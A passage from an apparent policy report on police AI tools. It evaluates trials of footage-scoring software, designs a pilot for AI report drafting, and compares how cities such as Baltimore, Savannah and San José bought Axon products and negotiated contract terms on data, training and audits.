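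The count of incidents almost certainly came from the software, because no research team could listen to every minute from 220 officers. An officer who learns what the software flags may stop insulting people, which is the purpose of the program, but may instead switch to insults it misses or say less near the microphone. All three would produce the same drop in the software's count. Telling them apart requires a measure that doesn't depend on the software, such as complaints, use of force, or ratings by people who watch a sample of the video.

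A trial of Truleo in two Arizona police departments, Apache Junction and Casa Grande, included some of these measures. The researchers randomly assigned officers to work with or without Truleo for six months. Their article, *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers*, reports these results:

| Outcome | Who produces the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "High Professionalism" ratings | Truleo | Higher with Truleo in both departments, but not significantly |
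| Use of force | Police departments | Significantly lower in Apache Junction; lower in some analyses of both departments together, but sensitive to corrections for multiple tests |
| Complaints, stops, arrests, citations | Police departments | Measured; no significant change in the article's summary |

A fall in use of force would matter far more to the public than better scores. But one significant result among twelve comparisons (six outcomes in each of two departments) is weak evidence. If Truleo had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be a 46% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. It is also odd that force fell when Truleo's own measure of professionalism barely moved, since Truleo is supposed to reduce force by making officers more professional. Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, had planned to include a third and larger agency,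 the Arizona Department of Public Safety, according to its *A Process and Outcome Evaluation of Automated Body-Worn Camera Review Technology*, but the published results don't cover it. A trial that size might have settled whether Truleo reduces force.

Nobody has shown very convincingly that scores of this kind measure conduct. The National Policing Institute's *AI in Policing* states that AI scores "align closely with independent human raters", but *Artificial intelligence in police research* reports less encouraging results from running a program called TrustStat on Virginia Beach footage that human coders had already analyzed. Officers who kept repeating commands got lower scores for respect, with a correlation of -0.38, so the behavior accounts for about 14% of the variation in the scores. For empathy the correlation was 0.22, or about 5%. The software's "clarity" score went up when officers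 issued more commands and down when the coders noted empathy.

TrustStat reached the same broad conclusion as the human coders, that a training course in de-escalation had improved how officers communicated. But the coders found that trained officers repeated commands less often, while TrustStat's scores showed improvement in respect, calm and tone. Polis Solutions, the company that makes TrustStat, also sells the training course, so its software was in effect evaluating the company's own product. When the researchers asked how TrustStat calculates its scores, the company refused to explain, citing trade secrets. Researchers can partly make up for this by comparing the scores with other data, but an officer who gets a low score has no such check.

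Officers' unions therefore have reason to object to such scores. They also object to the price of AI. In Pima County, Arizona, the sheriff's deputies' union helped defeat a proposed ten-year, $45 million contract with Axon, partly because deputies feared it would use up money for hiring and keeping officers, according to Proof News. A department can answer the objection about price with a measured saving, if there is one, but not with a promise about privacy.

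The department should decide who may see the scores before it turns the software on. If only the officer sees them, the union will probably have few complaints, but the software may change little. The Arizona researchers theorize that cameras restrain officers who believe someone will review the footage. If supervisors see every score, they may start using the scores in evaluations and promotions, although no trial has validated them for those uses. A reasonable compromise is to show the officer and one supervisor the flagged moments along with the video, and to allow discipline only after a person has watched the recording and found a violation. The rules should state that serious misconduct must still go to internal affairs, because a chief can't ignore an assault that the software found. The civilian oversight body could receive department-wide figures and a random sample of flagged and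 unflagged encounters.

People outside the police may accept such a program more readily than the unions do. For *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues brought together 30 British police officers, community representatives and academics to assess 13 uses of AI. Five groups rated AI review of footage for misconduct. Four called it a medium risk, acceptable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks, and the fifth rated it between low and medium. The organizers recruited mostly people already working on racial bias, so the results don't measure public opinion.

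### A local pilot

A department can learn how the current version of a product will work on its own calls, with its own settings, which the published trials can't show, by running a pilot with a better design than the usual free trial. Heber City gave Draft One to some weekday officers and Code Four, a rival product, to weekend officers. If the weekend reports had been worse, nobody could have known whether the cause was Code Four or the kind of calls officers get on weekends.

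Random assignment avoids this. A department with 80 patrol officers who each write about six reports a month, roughly the rate in Manchester's year of data, could draw lots within each shift to give 40 of them the software for three months. Each group would write about 720 reports. A department that has bought the software but not yet switched it on can do the same when it does. The police in Kennewick, Washington, for example, bought Axon's AI functions but told Proof News that they had not yet activated them because they first wanted to decide when officers should use them.

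The department should choose its settings, including any planted errors and required edits, before the trial starts and keep them throughout. The trial should include different kinds of incident. On the Just Science podcast, Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, said that a short encounter in the field differs greatly from a detective's long interview, and that slang may confuse the software. He also expects officers to check drafts carefully at first and then relax, so a three-month trial is better than a three-week one, and the analysis should compare errors in the first month with errors in the last.

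The pilot should time the whole report, including data entry, but exclude periods when the officer was away on a call. Those periods probably made Manchester's main analysis very imprecise. The department should also decide in advance how large a saving would justify the purchase. At the price in Flagstaff's quote, $52.89 per license per month, Draft One costs about $8.80 per report for an officer who uses it for six reports a month. If an hour of an officer's time costs $60, the software has to save about nine minutes per report to pay for itself.

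To test accuracy, raters compare the signed reports from both groups with the recordings. Axon's reviewers didn't do this, and it seems Adams's supervisors didn't either. Someone first removes names and any mention of AI from the reports. Axon had to exclude one narrative from its study because the text referred to Draft One. The raters could be a retired sergeant, a prosecutor and a defense lawyer. They work from a short list of serious errors: words attributed to the wrong person, events that didn't happen, events in the wrong order, and omissions that could affect an arrest, a charge or a finding on force. Two raters should grade some of the same reports so the department knows how often they agree. The department should also keep the AI's original drafts during the pilot, to separate the software's errors from the officers'.

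The number of reports to grade depends on how precise the answer must be. Suppose that about 5% of reports contain a serious error, and the department wants to know the rate to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The standard formula gives

1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 456 reports.

That is for one group, and comparing the groups can take far more, as the table shows. The table's last three rows assume an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and the last row also uses the spread of writing times in Manchester's older records.

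| What the department wants to know | Reports needed |
|---|---|
| An error rate of about 5%, to within 2 points | 456 |
| Whether AI raises the error rate from 5% to 10% | About 430 in each group |
| Whether AI raises the error rate from 5% to 7% | About 2,200 in each group |
| Whether AI saves 10 minutes per report | About 350 in each group |

Grading 456 reports from each group would therefore detect a doubling of errors but would probably not detect a rise from 5% to 7%. At 45 minutes per report, grading all 912 would take one rater 684 hours, or about four months of full-time work. Paying for that work would be a real expense, but a small one compared with the price of a ten-year contract.

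These numbers hold only if every report is independent, but reports by the same officer are not, because some officers are always slow or careless. In Manchester, differences between officers accounted for about a tenth of the variation in time on ordinary reports. At 18 reports per officer, 1,440 reports would therefore give only as much information as about 530 independent ones. Comparing each officer's times with their times before the pilot recovers much of the lost information. For the error count, it is better to grade a few reports from every officer than many from a few.

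Most departments are too small to run a pilot like this alone. About three quarters of American law enforcement agencies have fewer than 25 officers, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At Manchester's rate, 25 officers would need about six months to write 912 reports. Several neighboring agencies could run one pilot together, especially if they share a prosecutor.

A pilot on real cases also needs a stopping rule, because a false sentence in a report can send someone to jail. Raters should grade reports as they come in, and the department should pause the pilot at once if an error from a draft contributes to an arrest or a charge. It should also stop the pilot if 11 or more of the first 100 AI-assisted reports contain a serious error, even if none of the errors has led to an arrest or a charge. With that limit, the department would stop the pilot by mistake about 1% of the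 time if the true error rate is 5%, and would stop it about 90% of the time if the true rate is 15%. Officers make serious errors without AI too, so the department should grade 100 older reports first. If 10% of those contain a serious error, the limit has to be higher.

Footage-review software needs a longer pilot, because the outcomes that matter most are rare. Suppose 200 officers take part, and the 100 without the software receive 50 complaints in six months. If the software cut complaints by 30%, the group with it would receive 35, and the department would have only slightly more than a one in three chance of getting a statistically significant result. Running the pilot for two years or joining with other departments would help. The department could also have people rate a random sample of encounters from both groups, without knowing which officers had the software, because encounters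 are much more common than complaints.

The department should publish the plan before the pilot starts and the results when it ends, even if it decides not to buy. The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a federal advisory body, recommended making such results public in its draft *Field Testing Law Enforcement AI Tools*. Other departments learned of Anchorage's three months of experience mainly because a deputy chief talked to a reporter, and he gave no figures they could compare with their own.

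## Choosing how to buy

A department that is satisfied with its pilot still has to choose a legal route for the purchase, and that choice affects how much people outside the department can learn before the city signs. When a city asks for competing bids, it publishes its requirements, and rival companies respond with products and prices. Baltimore, San José and Savannah, Georgia, recently moved to spend more with Axon without seeking competing bids.

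### What each route makes public

In a competitive purchase, the city writes a request for proposals that sets out what the system has to do, and any company may respond. Staff score the offers and recommend a winner. A losing company can usually appeal, and it has the money and expertise to do that well. For AI, the request may be the most important step. If the city requires the software to keep the original draft, and publishes that requirement before anyone has quoted a price, vendors have to compete on it.

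In a sole-source purchase, the city buys from one named vendor without competing bids. Staff explain in writing why no other vendor is suitable, so the public can read the argument and the price but has no other offers to compare them with. In a cooperative purchase, the city buys under a contract that another public body or purchasing group has already put out to bid. An amendment adds money, time or products to a contract the city already has.

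When a grant or donation covers the cost, at least at first, the city may skip bidding, and elected officials may not look closely at the purchase until the money runs out. Josh Hawley, a Missouri senator who chairs a subcommittee on crime, wrote to Axon's chief executive about the company's surveillance cameras and demanded documents on pilot programs, discounted or donated equipment, and any help Axon had given customers in getting grants (Hawley, 2026).

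Local law varies, but the routes usually compare like this:

| Route | Specifications | Rival offers | Evaluation scores | Hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive bids | Public before vendors quote a price | Usually public after the award | Usually public after the award | Usually a vote on the award |
| Sole source | Seldom any; a memo defends the choice | None | None | Usually a vote above a set price |
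| Cooperative purchase | Written by the lead buyer, not the city | On file with the lead buyer | On file with the lead buyer | Depends on price and local rules |
| Amendment | Those of the original contract | None for the addition | None for the addition | Often a vote on the increase alone |
| Grant or donation | Perhaps a grant application | None, unless the city puts the grant money out to bid | None, with the same exception | Often a vote to accept the money or gift |

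A cooperative purchase can make a lot of information public if the city attaches the right documents to its contract. In December 2024 the City of San Diego arranged to buy My90, Axon's software for surveying people about their contact with the police, for up to $978,000 through a contract from Sourcewell, a purchasing group for public bodies. Sourcewell had requested proposals for public safety video systems in August 2023, due October 12, and awarded Axon a contract in February 2024. San Diego's purchasing agent had to certify in writing that using this contract was in the city's interest and to its economic advantage. The city attached Sourcewell's request, Axon's response and Axon's prices to its own contract, so residents can check what Axon promised, but it did not attach the rivals' offers.

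The competition behind a cooperative purchase may also be out of date. Companies bid for the Sourcewell contract in October 2023, but Axon didn't add most of the AI functions in the earlier inventory until 2025 and 2026, so Sourcewell can't have compared them with rival products. A department that adds report drafting or video search under such a contract is buying something no rival had a chance to bid on, even though the paperwork describes a competitive process.

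Savannah's paperwork is less clear about whether there was a competition. In May 2026, the police there asked the city council to merge four Axon agreements into one ten-year agreement. The title of the agenda item, City of Savannah's *Authorize the City Manager to Execute a Contract Consolidation with Expanded Services* (2026), gives a maximum of $1,513,930.45, which is the cost of the first year. The ten-year cost, $26,833,680, appears only in the description underneath.

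The same description presents the deal as a cooperative purchase through the Sourcewell contract, but the form with the purchasing staff's notes, City of Savannah's *Axon Contract Consolidation*, lists the procurement type as "Sole Source". For a cooperative purchase, the city has to show that somebody held a competition that covered these products, while for a sole-source purchase it has to explain why a competition would be pointless. The agenda item also gives the Sourcewell contract's expiration date as December 2017, almost six years before Sourcewell asked for proposals. San Diego's contract suggests that the right year is 2027. If so, the Sourcewell contract will expire in the first of Savannah's ten years unless Sourcewell extends it.

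Savannah did keep the option to reconsider the agreement each year, because it runs for one year with nine annual renewals. That option protects the city only if someone reviews the agreement before each renewal.

Even when a contract goes to a public vote, residents may have little time to review it. Activists in Bozeman, Montana, learned on a Thursday in October 2026 that an Axon contract was on the next Tuesday's consent agenda, according to Fight Back! News' *Bozeman police, city commission sign Axon contract amid public outcries* (2026), which sides with the activists. Officials normally approve the items on a consent agenda together without debate. Residents objected at the meeting, but the city signed the contract. Five days is very little time to review this kind of document. San Diego's file for My90, a minor product, is 230 pages long.

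### Baltimore's two contracts

Baltimore bought police equipment first by amending an existing contract and then through sole-source purchasing. The city signed a body camera contract with Axon in 2016 for about $11.7 million. In *Zeke Cohen flags spending on high-tech police equipment*, Mark Reutter (2026) of the local news site Baltimore Brew counted seven amendments, which added cameras, Tasers and cloud storage and brought the contract to $37.7 million.

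Other published totals differ, but most can be reconciled. The Banner listed additions of $8.6 million in 2018 and $13.2 million in June 2020, for a total of $33.5 million. *Baltimore to spend a record amount on new police technology* (Reutter, 2026) gave $35 million for the same date. The Banner named only two of the seven amendments, so smaller ones may account for the difference. The last addition, $2.5 million in June 2026, brings the $35 million to about $37.7 million, allowing for rounding.

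Reutter's third figure, $46 million spent by the time the contract expired, exceeds the approved total by about $8 million. The police commissioner attributed the June addition to an "incorrect contract draw down", so the department may have charged more to the contract than the board had approved, or the $46 million may include purchases under other approvals. The $37.7 million total is the better figure for what the city authorized.

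The June addition also shows the weakness of amendments. The city's spending board, the Board of Estimates, approved it without discussion. The $2.5 million was to correct the books, and the city already owed Axon the money when members voted. Zeke Cohen, the council president, voted against it anyway. His spokesperson said in a statement that the city had become "deeply entangled with Axon".

A month earlier the board had approved the much larger replacement contract, for $153,217,966.56 over ten years. *After Motorola says it could drastically cut the price* (Reutter, 2026) reports that police and procurement officials told the board they had not looked at rival companies' products or prices. A procurement memo gave the main reason, which was that a change of vendor would require "a complete hardware overhaul". But the new contract also replaces cameras and Tasers, so the city will pay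 for new hardware either way. The extra cost of switching would come from moving years of recordings, connecting the new platform to the department's other systems and retraining officers. That cost could well be large, but without a rival's price the board couldn't tell whether it was larger than the possible savings.

The police told The Banner that Axon cost them $5.9 million in 2025, and that the new contract costs about $10 million a year for the first two years, when the AI is free. If they keep the AI after that, the cost rises to about $16 million a year. Reutter gives the exact figures as $10.1 million and $16.6 million. The whole $153 million award equals two years at the lower price and eight at the higher.

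The board therefore approved a total that assumes the police will keep the AI. The difference of $6.5 million a year comes to $52 million over eight years, about a third of the contract, for functions the department has not yet tested. The free period works much like a donation, because by mid-2028 officers will have used the software for two years and nobody will have compared its price with another company's.

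The police attributed the first increase, from $5.9 million to $10 million, to inflation. Inflation cannot explain a rise of about 70%, but new products in the contract, such as interview rooms and virtual reality training, could explain much of it. Axon says the contract will save the city at least $7 million a year through bundling and higher productivity. The Manchester trial is a reason to doubt the productivity claim, at least for report writing.

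The price lines are also hard to interpret. Reutter lists virtual reality training at $48.2 million and the new Taser at $47.9 million. If the AI costs another $52 million, only about $5 million remains for ten years of cameras, storage and everything else, which is less than the department paid Axon in 2025 alone. At least one of these amounts must cover more than the item it is listed under. The city could have required bidders to price each part separately.

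### What Motorola offered

Mitchell Novak, a vice president at Motorola Solutions, asked the board to stop and take bids. He said the city was passing up "a minimum of 50% in savings, amounting to over $50 million". Half of $153 million is about $77 million, so either the 50% applies to something smaller or he was giving a very cautious dollar figure. He did not state the base, and at least three readings fit:

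| Possible base | Amount | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| The contract without the $47.9 million Taser line | About $105 million | 50%, or about $53 million |
| Ten years at the first two years' price, without paid AI | About $101 million | 50%, or about $50.5 million |
| The whole contract | About $153 million | One third, or about $51 million |

The first reading is the most natural, because Motorola competes with Axon in cameras and software but not in Tasers. However, it depends on the doubtful price lines and on Motorola being able to supply the virtual reality training. The third reading comes from Novak's remark that Axon's prices are 50 to 100% higher than Motorola's. On those figures, switching would save a third if Axon charges 50% more and half if it charges twice as much, so 50% would be the most the city could save, not the minimum.

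Novak was also trying to win a sale, and he had not submitted a binding offer. His statement is weak evidence that Baltimore overpaid by $50 million, but it was a strong reason to find out. He also claimed that Axon cuts its first quotes by more than 65% when it learns that Motorola plans to bid. If that is even partly true, the city could have asked for bids, chosen Axon and still paid less.

The board approved the contract moments later. On the same day it deferred a $3.6 million contract for police background checks because a competitor had protested.

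CBS News' *Baltimore police to get upgraded body-worn cameras, Tasers* reported that Cohen abstained. But Reutter, who named all five voters, reported that Cohen voted no and the comptroller, Bill Henry, abstained. The Banner, which interviewed Cohen two days after the vote, also reported that he voted against the contract. CBS News probably confused him with Henry.

The city can still get some competition. Before the higher price begins in 2028, it could ask several companies, including Axon, to bid on transcription, search and report drafting, while Axon continues to supply the cameras and storage. Other companies' software would need access to the recordings, so the city should find out well before 2028 whether Axon will allow that and what it will charge.

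### The case for one vendor

Officials who stay with one vendor have good reasons. Baltimore's police work under a federal consent decree, and they warned the board that switching could endanger the technology they use to comply with it. A department that changes evidence platforms has to train officers on the new system and keep old recordings available for trials and appeals, perhaps for decades. Savannah's police argued that managing four separate agreements took staff time and money.

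A single vendor can also make errors easier to trace. In the earlier example, an officer's remark about pills appeared in a report as the driver's statement. If one company supplied the camera, the transcript and the draft, the department could trace the remark through one set of logs, and the vendor couldn't blame another firm's software. With three vendors, each might explain only part of what happened. The advantage holds only if the vendor keeps good logs and lets the department read them.

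Bundles can also save money, and San José's officials explained the tradeoff more openly than Baltimore's did. In October 2025, San José's city council voted unanimously to combine its body camera and Taser agreements with Axon and extend them to June 2031. Local News Matters reported a cost of $17.4 million over the five years from July 2026, about $9.3 million more than before. Police Chief Paul Joseph told the council in a memo that the combined agreement would save $6.6 million.

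In the same memo he warned that a large bundle bought without competition "does not align with best practices for ensuring market competition and price fairness". He added that costs could rise further after 2031, because Axon controls both the market and its technology. The mayor, Matt Mahan, asked about "platform dependence" and said he couldn't tell how competitive the market was. Joseph still recommended the deal. He told the council that Axon's product was the best and most cost-effective, and that the city could leave on 30 days' notice.

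The $6.6 million is a saving compared with other estimates from Axon. It is good evidence that the bundle costs less than buying the same things from Axon separately, but not of what Motorola would charge. Axon had also influenced the timing by planning to end support for San José's Taser 7 at the end of the year, and a city that has to replace one product by a deadline has less time to shop for the others.

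San José could use its right to leave to stop paying for a system it no longer wants, or threaten to leave when Axon proposes a higher price. But a police department can't replace its cameras and move its evidence in 30 days. The threat also works only if Axon believes the city could switch to another vendor, and the memo suggests the city may not have one.

Even so, San José handled the decision better than Baltimore. The official who wanted the contract had warned San José's council in writing, so its members knew what they were giving up and that prices could jump in 2031.

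Bidding does not guarantee a different vendor or a fair process. Reutter recounts a dispute in St. Louis, where police had paid a company called Utility about $6 million for body cameras and other technology. In 2024, the police chief used an existing state agreement to sign a contract with Axon for nearly $26 million. After questions about the deal, the city asked for bids. Utility and Axon both responded, and Axon won. Utility appealed, and a whistleblower alleged bid rigging. A new oversight committee later approved the contract again, despite a federal investigation.

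The bidding in St. Louis gave Utility something to appeal and left documents that investigators could examine, even though the same company won. A sole-source purchase has no scores to manipulate and no losing bidder with a reason to look for irregularities.

A department that expects to stay with its vendor can still check the market cheaply. About 18 months before the contract ends, it could send the main rivals a short list of requirements and ask for written prices that list AI separately from cameras and storage. It could then publish the answers along with its own estimate of the cost of switching. If the current vendor is still the best option, the department has a much better argument for a sole-source purchase than Baltimore had. The department should also tell the council if no rival replies.

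### The antitrust cases over VieVu

The antitrust suit against Axon is about this shortage of rivals. In May 2018, Axon bought VieVu, its closest competitor in body cameras, from the equipment maker Safariland. Safariland also agreed not to compete with Axon for at least ten years. Baltimore and the two other local governments are suing Axon and Safariland over the deal. They allege that VieVu had kept prices down, and that in New York City it bid $6.4 million against Axon's $17 million.

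Kirsch set out the price figures they allege in his January 2025 ruling:

| Axon product | 2017 | Later price |
|---|---|---|
| Body camera, average selling price | $169.07 | $489.80 in 2022 |
| Camera dock | $414.44 | $1,043.06 in 2022 |
| Axon Evidence license, per year | $243.34 | $468 in 2020 |

These increases are far above inflation, but an average selling price also rises when customers buy better models, and a camera from 2022 could do more than one from 2017. The low 2017 price is also a questionable baseline. Axon (2026) said in a securities filing that VieVu was insolvent when Axon bought it, and if so, VieVu might not have been able to keep its prices that low. The governments have a good answer to these objections, which is that Safariland, by their account, predicted the sale would greatly improve Axon's ability to raise prices.

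Not all of Axon's critics believe it has an illegal monopoly. Techdirt's *Three Cities Sue Axon; Claim It Has A Monopoly On Body Cams* (2024) expressed dislike and distrust of the company but suggested that it might just be better at business than its competitors. That may be true, but a city with only one realistic supplier has little bargaining power either way.

Kirsch let the claims for damages over body cameras go ahead. He dismissed the claims about Tasers and the request for an injunction, which could have forced Axon to undo the purchase. To get an injunction, the governments had to show that they faced future harm, but their complaint did not state that Baltimore was a current customer, although it was. Fifteen months after the ruling, Baltimore agreed to buy from Axon for another ten years.

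The governments amended their complaint and renewed their attempt to make Axon sell the company, and in May 2025 they were defending the new complaint in court, according to Law360. In its May 2026 filing, Axon reported that the case was still pending and denied all the allegations. Cohen Milstein, the law firm representing Baltimore, also lists the case as current.

The earlier federal case ended without a decision on whether the purchase was legal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, filed a complaint against Axon in 2020. Safariland settled that June, after the two companies canceled their agreements not to compete. Axon instead challenged the commission's constitutional authority in court. In October 2023 the FTC dropped its complaint because it expected years of further litigation before anyone could rule on the purchase. Axon correctly stresses that the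 dismissal came without conditions, and Cohen Milstein correctly stresses that the commission stood by its allegations, but neither fact settles whether Axon broke the law. The commission later asked to file a brief supporting the local governments, but Kirsch refused.

A city with a contract to renew shouldn't wait for the suit to end. If the governments win damages, they and perhaps other past customers will get money back, but that won't create a competitor. A forced sale might not create one either, since Axon stopped developing new VieVu hardware and software after the purchase, according to Cohen Milstein.

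### Replacing Flock with Axon

Cities have recently shown that they can leave a police technology vendor, though the one they left was Flock Safety, not Axon. Flock runs the best-known network of license plate readers, cameras that record passing vehicles and let police search the results. Hawley says Flock advertises more than 120,000 cameras and 20 billion vehicle scans a month. *Cities Drop Flock, Expand Surveillance With Axon* (Kyrylenko, 2026) describes cities across the country as backing away from Flock after months of controversy and replacing it with Axon.

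The audits Hawley cites show why some places left. Los Angeles police ended their contract after an audit found that officers had stopped 161 vehicles in two months because the system had wrongly flagged them as stolen. Police in St. Charles County, Missouri, left after an audit found that a civilian employee had run searches for personal reasons. These examples are encouraging in one way, because somebody checked the records, found a problem and had the power to end the contract. A camera on a pole is probably also easier to replace than a platform that holds ten years of evidence.

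It is unclear whether the cities gained control by moving to Axon. They would have gained some if, for example, the new system let them decide which outside agencies could search their data, or rejected searches that lacked a proper reason. A city can negotiate its own limits, so Landes goes a little too far in arguing, in *Cities Are Ditching Flock Safety Cameras*, that cities are merely swapping vendors and that only state law can end the cycle. But there is little public evidence that cities have obtained better limits by switching.

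Hayward, California, is a typical case. In August 2026 its council considered a five-year Axon package for up to $2,945,000, including drones and 64 replacement license plate readers. The title of the item, City of Hayward's *Adopt a Resolution (1) Authorizing the City Manager to Negotiate and Execute* (2026), covers the price, the equipment and the city manager's authority to sign cheaper amendments later, but not who may search the data or how long the city will keep it. Because the plate readers were bundled with the drones and other technology, a council member who wanted stricter rules for the readers would have had to hold up the rest.

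Axon faces some of the same complaints as Flock. In September, Hawley asked it whether nationwide searches are on by default, how often its alerts are wrong, and whether an officer can run a search with only "investigation" as the reason. A Milwaukee officer had allegedly done that on Flock while looking up his girlfriend's plate 124 times. Hawley told Axon that its internal policies are "in practice, the only safeguards" for the public. In November, *Miljontals bilister registrerade av AI-kameror* (Stenlund, 2026) reported a class action in San Francisco that accuses Axon of illegally collecting and storing data on millions of California drivers through a network of more than 1,000 cameras. No court has ruled on that accusation.

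Sacramento's conditions on its Axon contract, including the ban on sharing data by default, come closest to giving a city new control, but the city still has to get Axon to accept them. A city replacing Flock has the same opportunity. Before it signs, while Axon still wants the sale, it can ask the company Hawley's questions and put the answers in the public file.

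## Writing the contract terms

After choosing a vendor, a city can still decide how much it will be able to monitor and stop later, but it loses most of that power when it signs the contract. The contract usually starts from the vendor's standard terms. Axon's *Master Services and Purchasing Agreement* (2026), released in July, covers almost everything the company sells. Axon's quotes link to the agreement instead of including it, so officials who want to read it have to find it separately.

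### Which terms apply

Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and Axon signed *New Public Safety Equipment, Hardware & Software*, a ten-year contract, on June 26, 2026. It costs $14,598,446.67, of which $5,181,413.47 (slightly more than a third) pays for the AI Era Plan. The contract includes detailed instructions for installing cameras in patrol cars, but only a link to Axon's terms.

Axon released its new terms the month after the city signed. Both parties must sign any change to the agreement, so the terms on Axon's website on June 26, 2026, probably still apply. But the contract does not identify that version, so in a dispute in 2033, the city would first have to establish which terms Axon had posted that day.

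Which version of the agreement applies could decide whether the city has a right to be told about problems with the AI. In version 25 of its *Master Services and Purchasing Agreement*, an undated earlier edition, Axon promised to disclose material limitations, risks and "Model Drift incidents", in which an AI model gets worse because its inputs or surroundings have changed. The AI section of the July terms has no such promise.

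The simplest protection is for the buyer to attach the vendor's terms to its own document and give that document priority. The City of Fulshear, Texas, did this in a contract for Tasers, attaching version 19.0 of the vendor's terms and making its own document the primary one. Fort Bend County's *Addendum to Axon Enterprise Inc.'s Agreement* (2024) accepts Axon's quote and terms "subject to the changes herein". An addendum is easier to negotiate than a rewritten agreement because the vendor's lawyers have only a few pages to review.

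The city should also check which document prevails if the contract documents conflict. Cedar Rapids bought through the Sourcewell cooperative contract, but its quote ranks Axon's terms above Sourcewell's, so Axon's standard wording could override any protection Sourcewell negotiated. San Diego ranked its own contract first and the Sourcewell agreement second.

Working out these terms takes time, and Axon's quotes expire quickly. Cedar Rapids had 19 days to accept its main quote. The sheriff's quote in Clackamas County's *Approval of a Governmental Contracting Addendum with Axon Enterprise* (2025) expired on the day of the board meeting. A city should send Axon its changes before asking for the final quote.

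### Who owns the recordings and the logs

Under the July terms, customers own their "Customer Content", which includes whatever they upload to the platform or generate with it. Transcripts and AI drafts therefore appear to belong to the department. But the definition excludes information about settings and usage. Axon independently controls any usage data that is personal data, including "query logs and metadata", and may use it to develop products.

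An auditor who wants to know which officer searched for people with red backpacks needs the platform's logs. The terms don't clearly make those logs the department's property, though they don't stop the department from reading them in the platform. The contract should list search histories, audit logs and AI drafts as city records.

Some products have their own terms, which override the general ones. Three of them are in Cedar Rapids's main bundle:

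- With the Taser Data Science Program, Axon gets a permanent license to use de-identified data from body camera footage and incident reports to evaluate Tasers.
- With Community Link, Axon may make money from residents' survey responses, although it must combine and de-identify anything it releases to others.
- With Fusus, Axon may use and disclose the customer's content for several purposes, including "data analytics".

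A clause stating that the city owns all its data, like the one Sacramento wants, would not necessarily cancel these licenses, because a company with permanent permission to use data has little need to own it. The addendum should state that the city's data terms override those of every individual product.

### Axon's data-use program

Axon enrolls every customer by default in the basic version of the Customer Experience Improvement Program, the product development program in the Clackamas prosecutor's quote. Axon's staff may view the de-identified content, but they may view the original only to carry out or check deletion. Before using content in a new way, Axon describes the purpose and the types of data on a public website and notifies participants.

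Axon may start the new use 15 days after that notice. Customers can opt out by email at any time, but Axon only "endeavors" to process the request within 15 days. If a department opts out the day after the notice, Axon could already be using its recordings when the opt-out takes effect. Axon may also keep any de-identified material it has made by then.

An older version of the terms, posted on the contract-collection website Law Insider as *Master Services and Purchasing Agreement. Axon Fleet Appendix*, required at least 30 days' notice, more than customers get now. In other ways the program has become less sweeping. Axon's *Master Services and Purchasing Agreement for Agency* (2022) allowed limited use of content from "all of its customers", while the July 2026 terms refer to "participating customers". But because enrollment is automatic, this change helps only customers who know about the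 program. Version 25's AI section required customers to "actively opt-in" to data sharing, but its appendix on the program enrolled them by default.

Axon also promises not to train its models on customer content "unless otherwise agreed to in writing". It's unclear how much this protects a customer in the program, because the customer accepts the program in writing by signing the quote, and the program's definition of de-identified material includes AI model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). In version 25, Axon said customers could agree separately to model training with redacted data. The July terms omit that explanation. A buyer should ask Axon whether it trains any model on material derived from customers' recordings, and put the answer in the contract.

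A good argument for taking part is that recordings of noisy roadside stops could help Axon build software that no longer attributes an officer's remark to the driver. But the recordings also include victims and children in their homes, who never agreed to help develop a product. A department that wants to contribute could opt out of the basic program and approve individual uses under a separate agreement that Axon offers.

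A city that negotiated an exemption years ago could lose it at renewal if it signs a quote like Cedar Rapids's. Under that quote, an older agreement between the city and Axon continues to apply only where it doesn't conflict with the program. To keep its exemption, a city should repeat it in the new contract and also send the opt-out email. In California, state law separately limits how vendors may use data from AI report drafting.

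### Subpoenas and other agencies

A prosecutor, a federal agency or a party to a lawsuit may ask Axon, rather than the police, for a recording. The general confidentiality clause lets each side disclose the other's information when the law requires it. A customer that receives a public records request for Axon's confidential information must warn Axon before disclosing it, but the clause doesn't require Axon to warn the customer when someone demands the customer's footage. Any assurance in Axon's online privacy notice is weaker than one in the contract, because the customer agrees to whatever version of the notice is current.

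Clackamas County's four-page addendum is better. It bars Axon from disclosing confidential county information except as the county directs, and requires Axon to report any unauthorized disclosure within two business days, including who received the information. But a report can't undo the disclosure. A stronger clause would require Axon to refer any request for footage to the county and, unless a court forbids it, to wait while the county decides whether to object.

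Under Axon's terms, the customer is mostly responsible for sharing between police agencies. The contract should therefore require Axon to leave sharing off by default, log every share, and never change the setting on its own. If a neighboring department has a copy of a city's footage, the city can lose control of it even with an excellent subpoena clause.

The Scottish Government hired Axon to provide the Digital Evidence Sharing Capability, a national service through which police, prosecutors and defense lawyers share evidence. The service runs on Microsoft's cloud. A pilot began in Dundee in January 2023. That April, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, formally required Police Scotland to explain whether the service complied with the strict British data protection rules for law enforcement. One concern was that American authorities could compel American companies to hand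 over data, even if they stored it in the United Kingdom.

Microsoft later told Scottish police bodies that it couldn't guarantee their data would always stay in the United Kingdom. The UK's data protection regulator concluded in 2024 that police could use such cloud services with suitable safeguards, and Scotland extended the service beyond the pilot. Plastow's intervention exposed the problem but did not stop the system, and it came after the pilot had begun, when changing the supplier or the cloud would have been expensive.

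American departments face less legal difficulty with an American vendor, but they should also ask who can open their files from abroad. Axon promises to store American customers' content in the United States, though people elsewhere may still have access to it. A buyer should therefore ask for a list of the subcontractors and the countries from which their staff can reach the data.

### Audits, tests and secrecy

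The July terms prohibit customers, and anyone they give access to, from using Axon's products to monitor the products' "performance, or functionality" or for other benchmarking, unless the agreement allows it. Version 25's list of restrictions did not include this ban. The July terms also require customers to check AI output for accuracy and watch for false positives, so a department's own checks are probably allowed. It is less clear whether a university may compare Draft One with a rival product, or whether a department may run a pilot with both. The contract should expressly allow the city, its auditor and researchers the city appoints to test the software and publish their findings.

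Clackamas County and its representatives may inspect, audit and copy Axon's accounting records and "any other records" about its performance, which Axon must keep for six years. That wording could cover internal tests of the AI. Axon might argue that it covers only deliveries and invoices, so a new contract should name accuracy tests, error reports and software versions.

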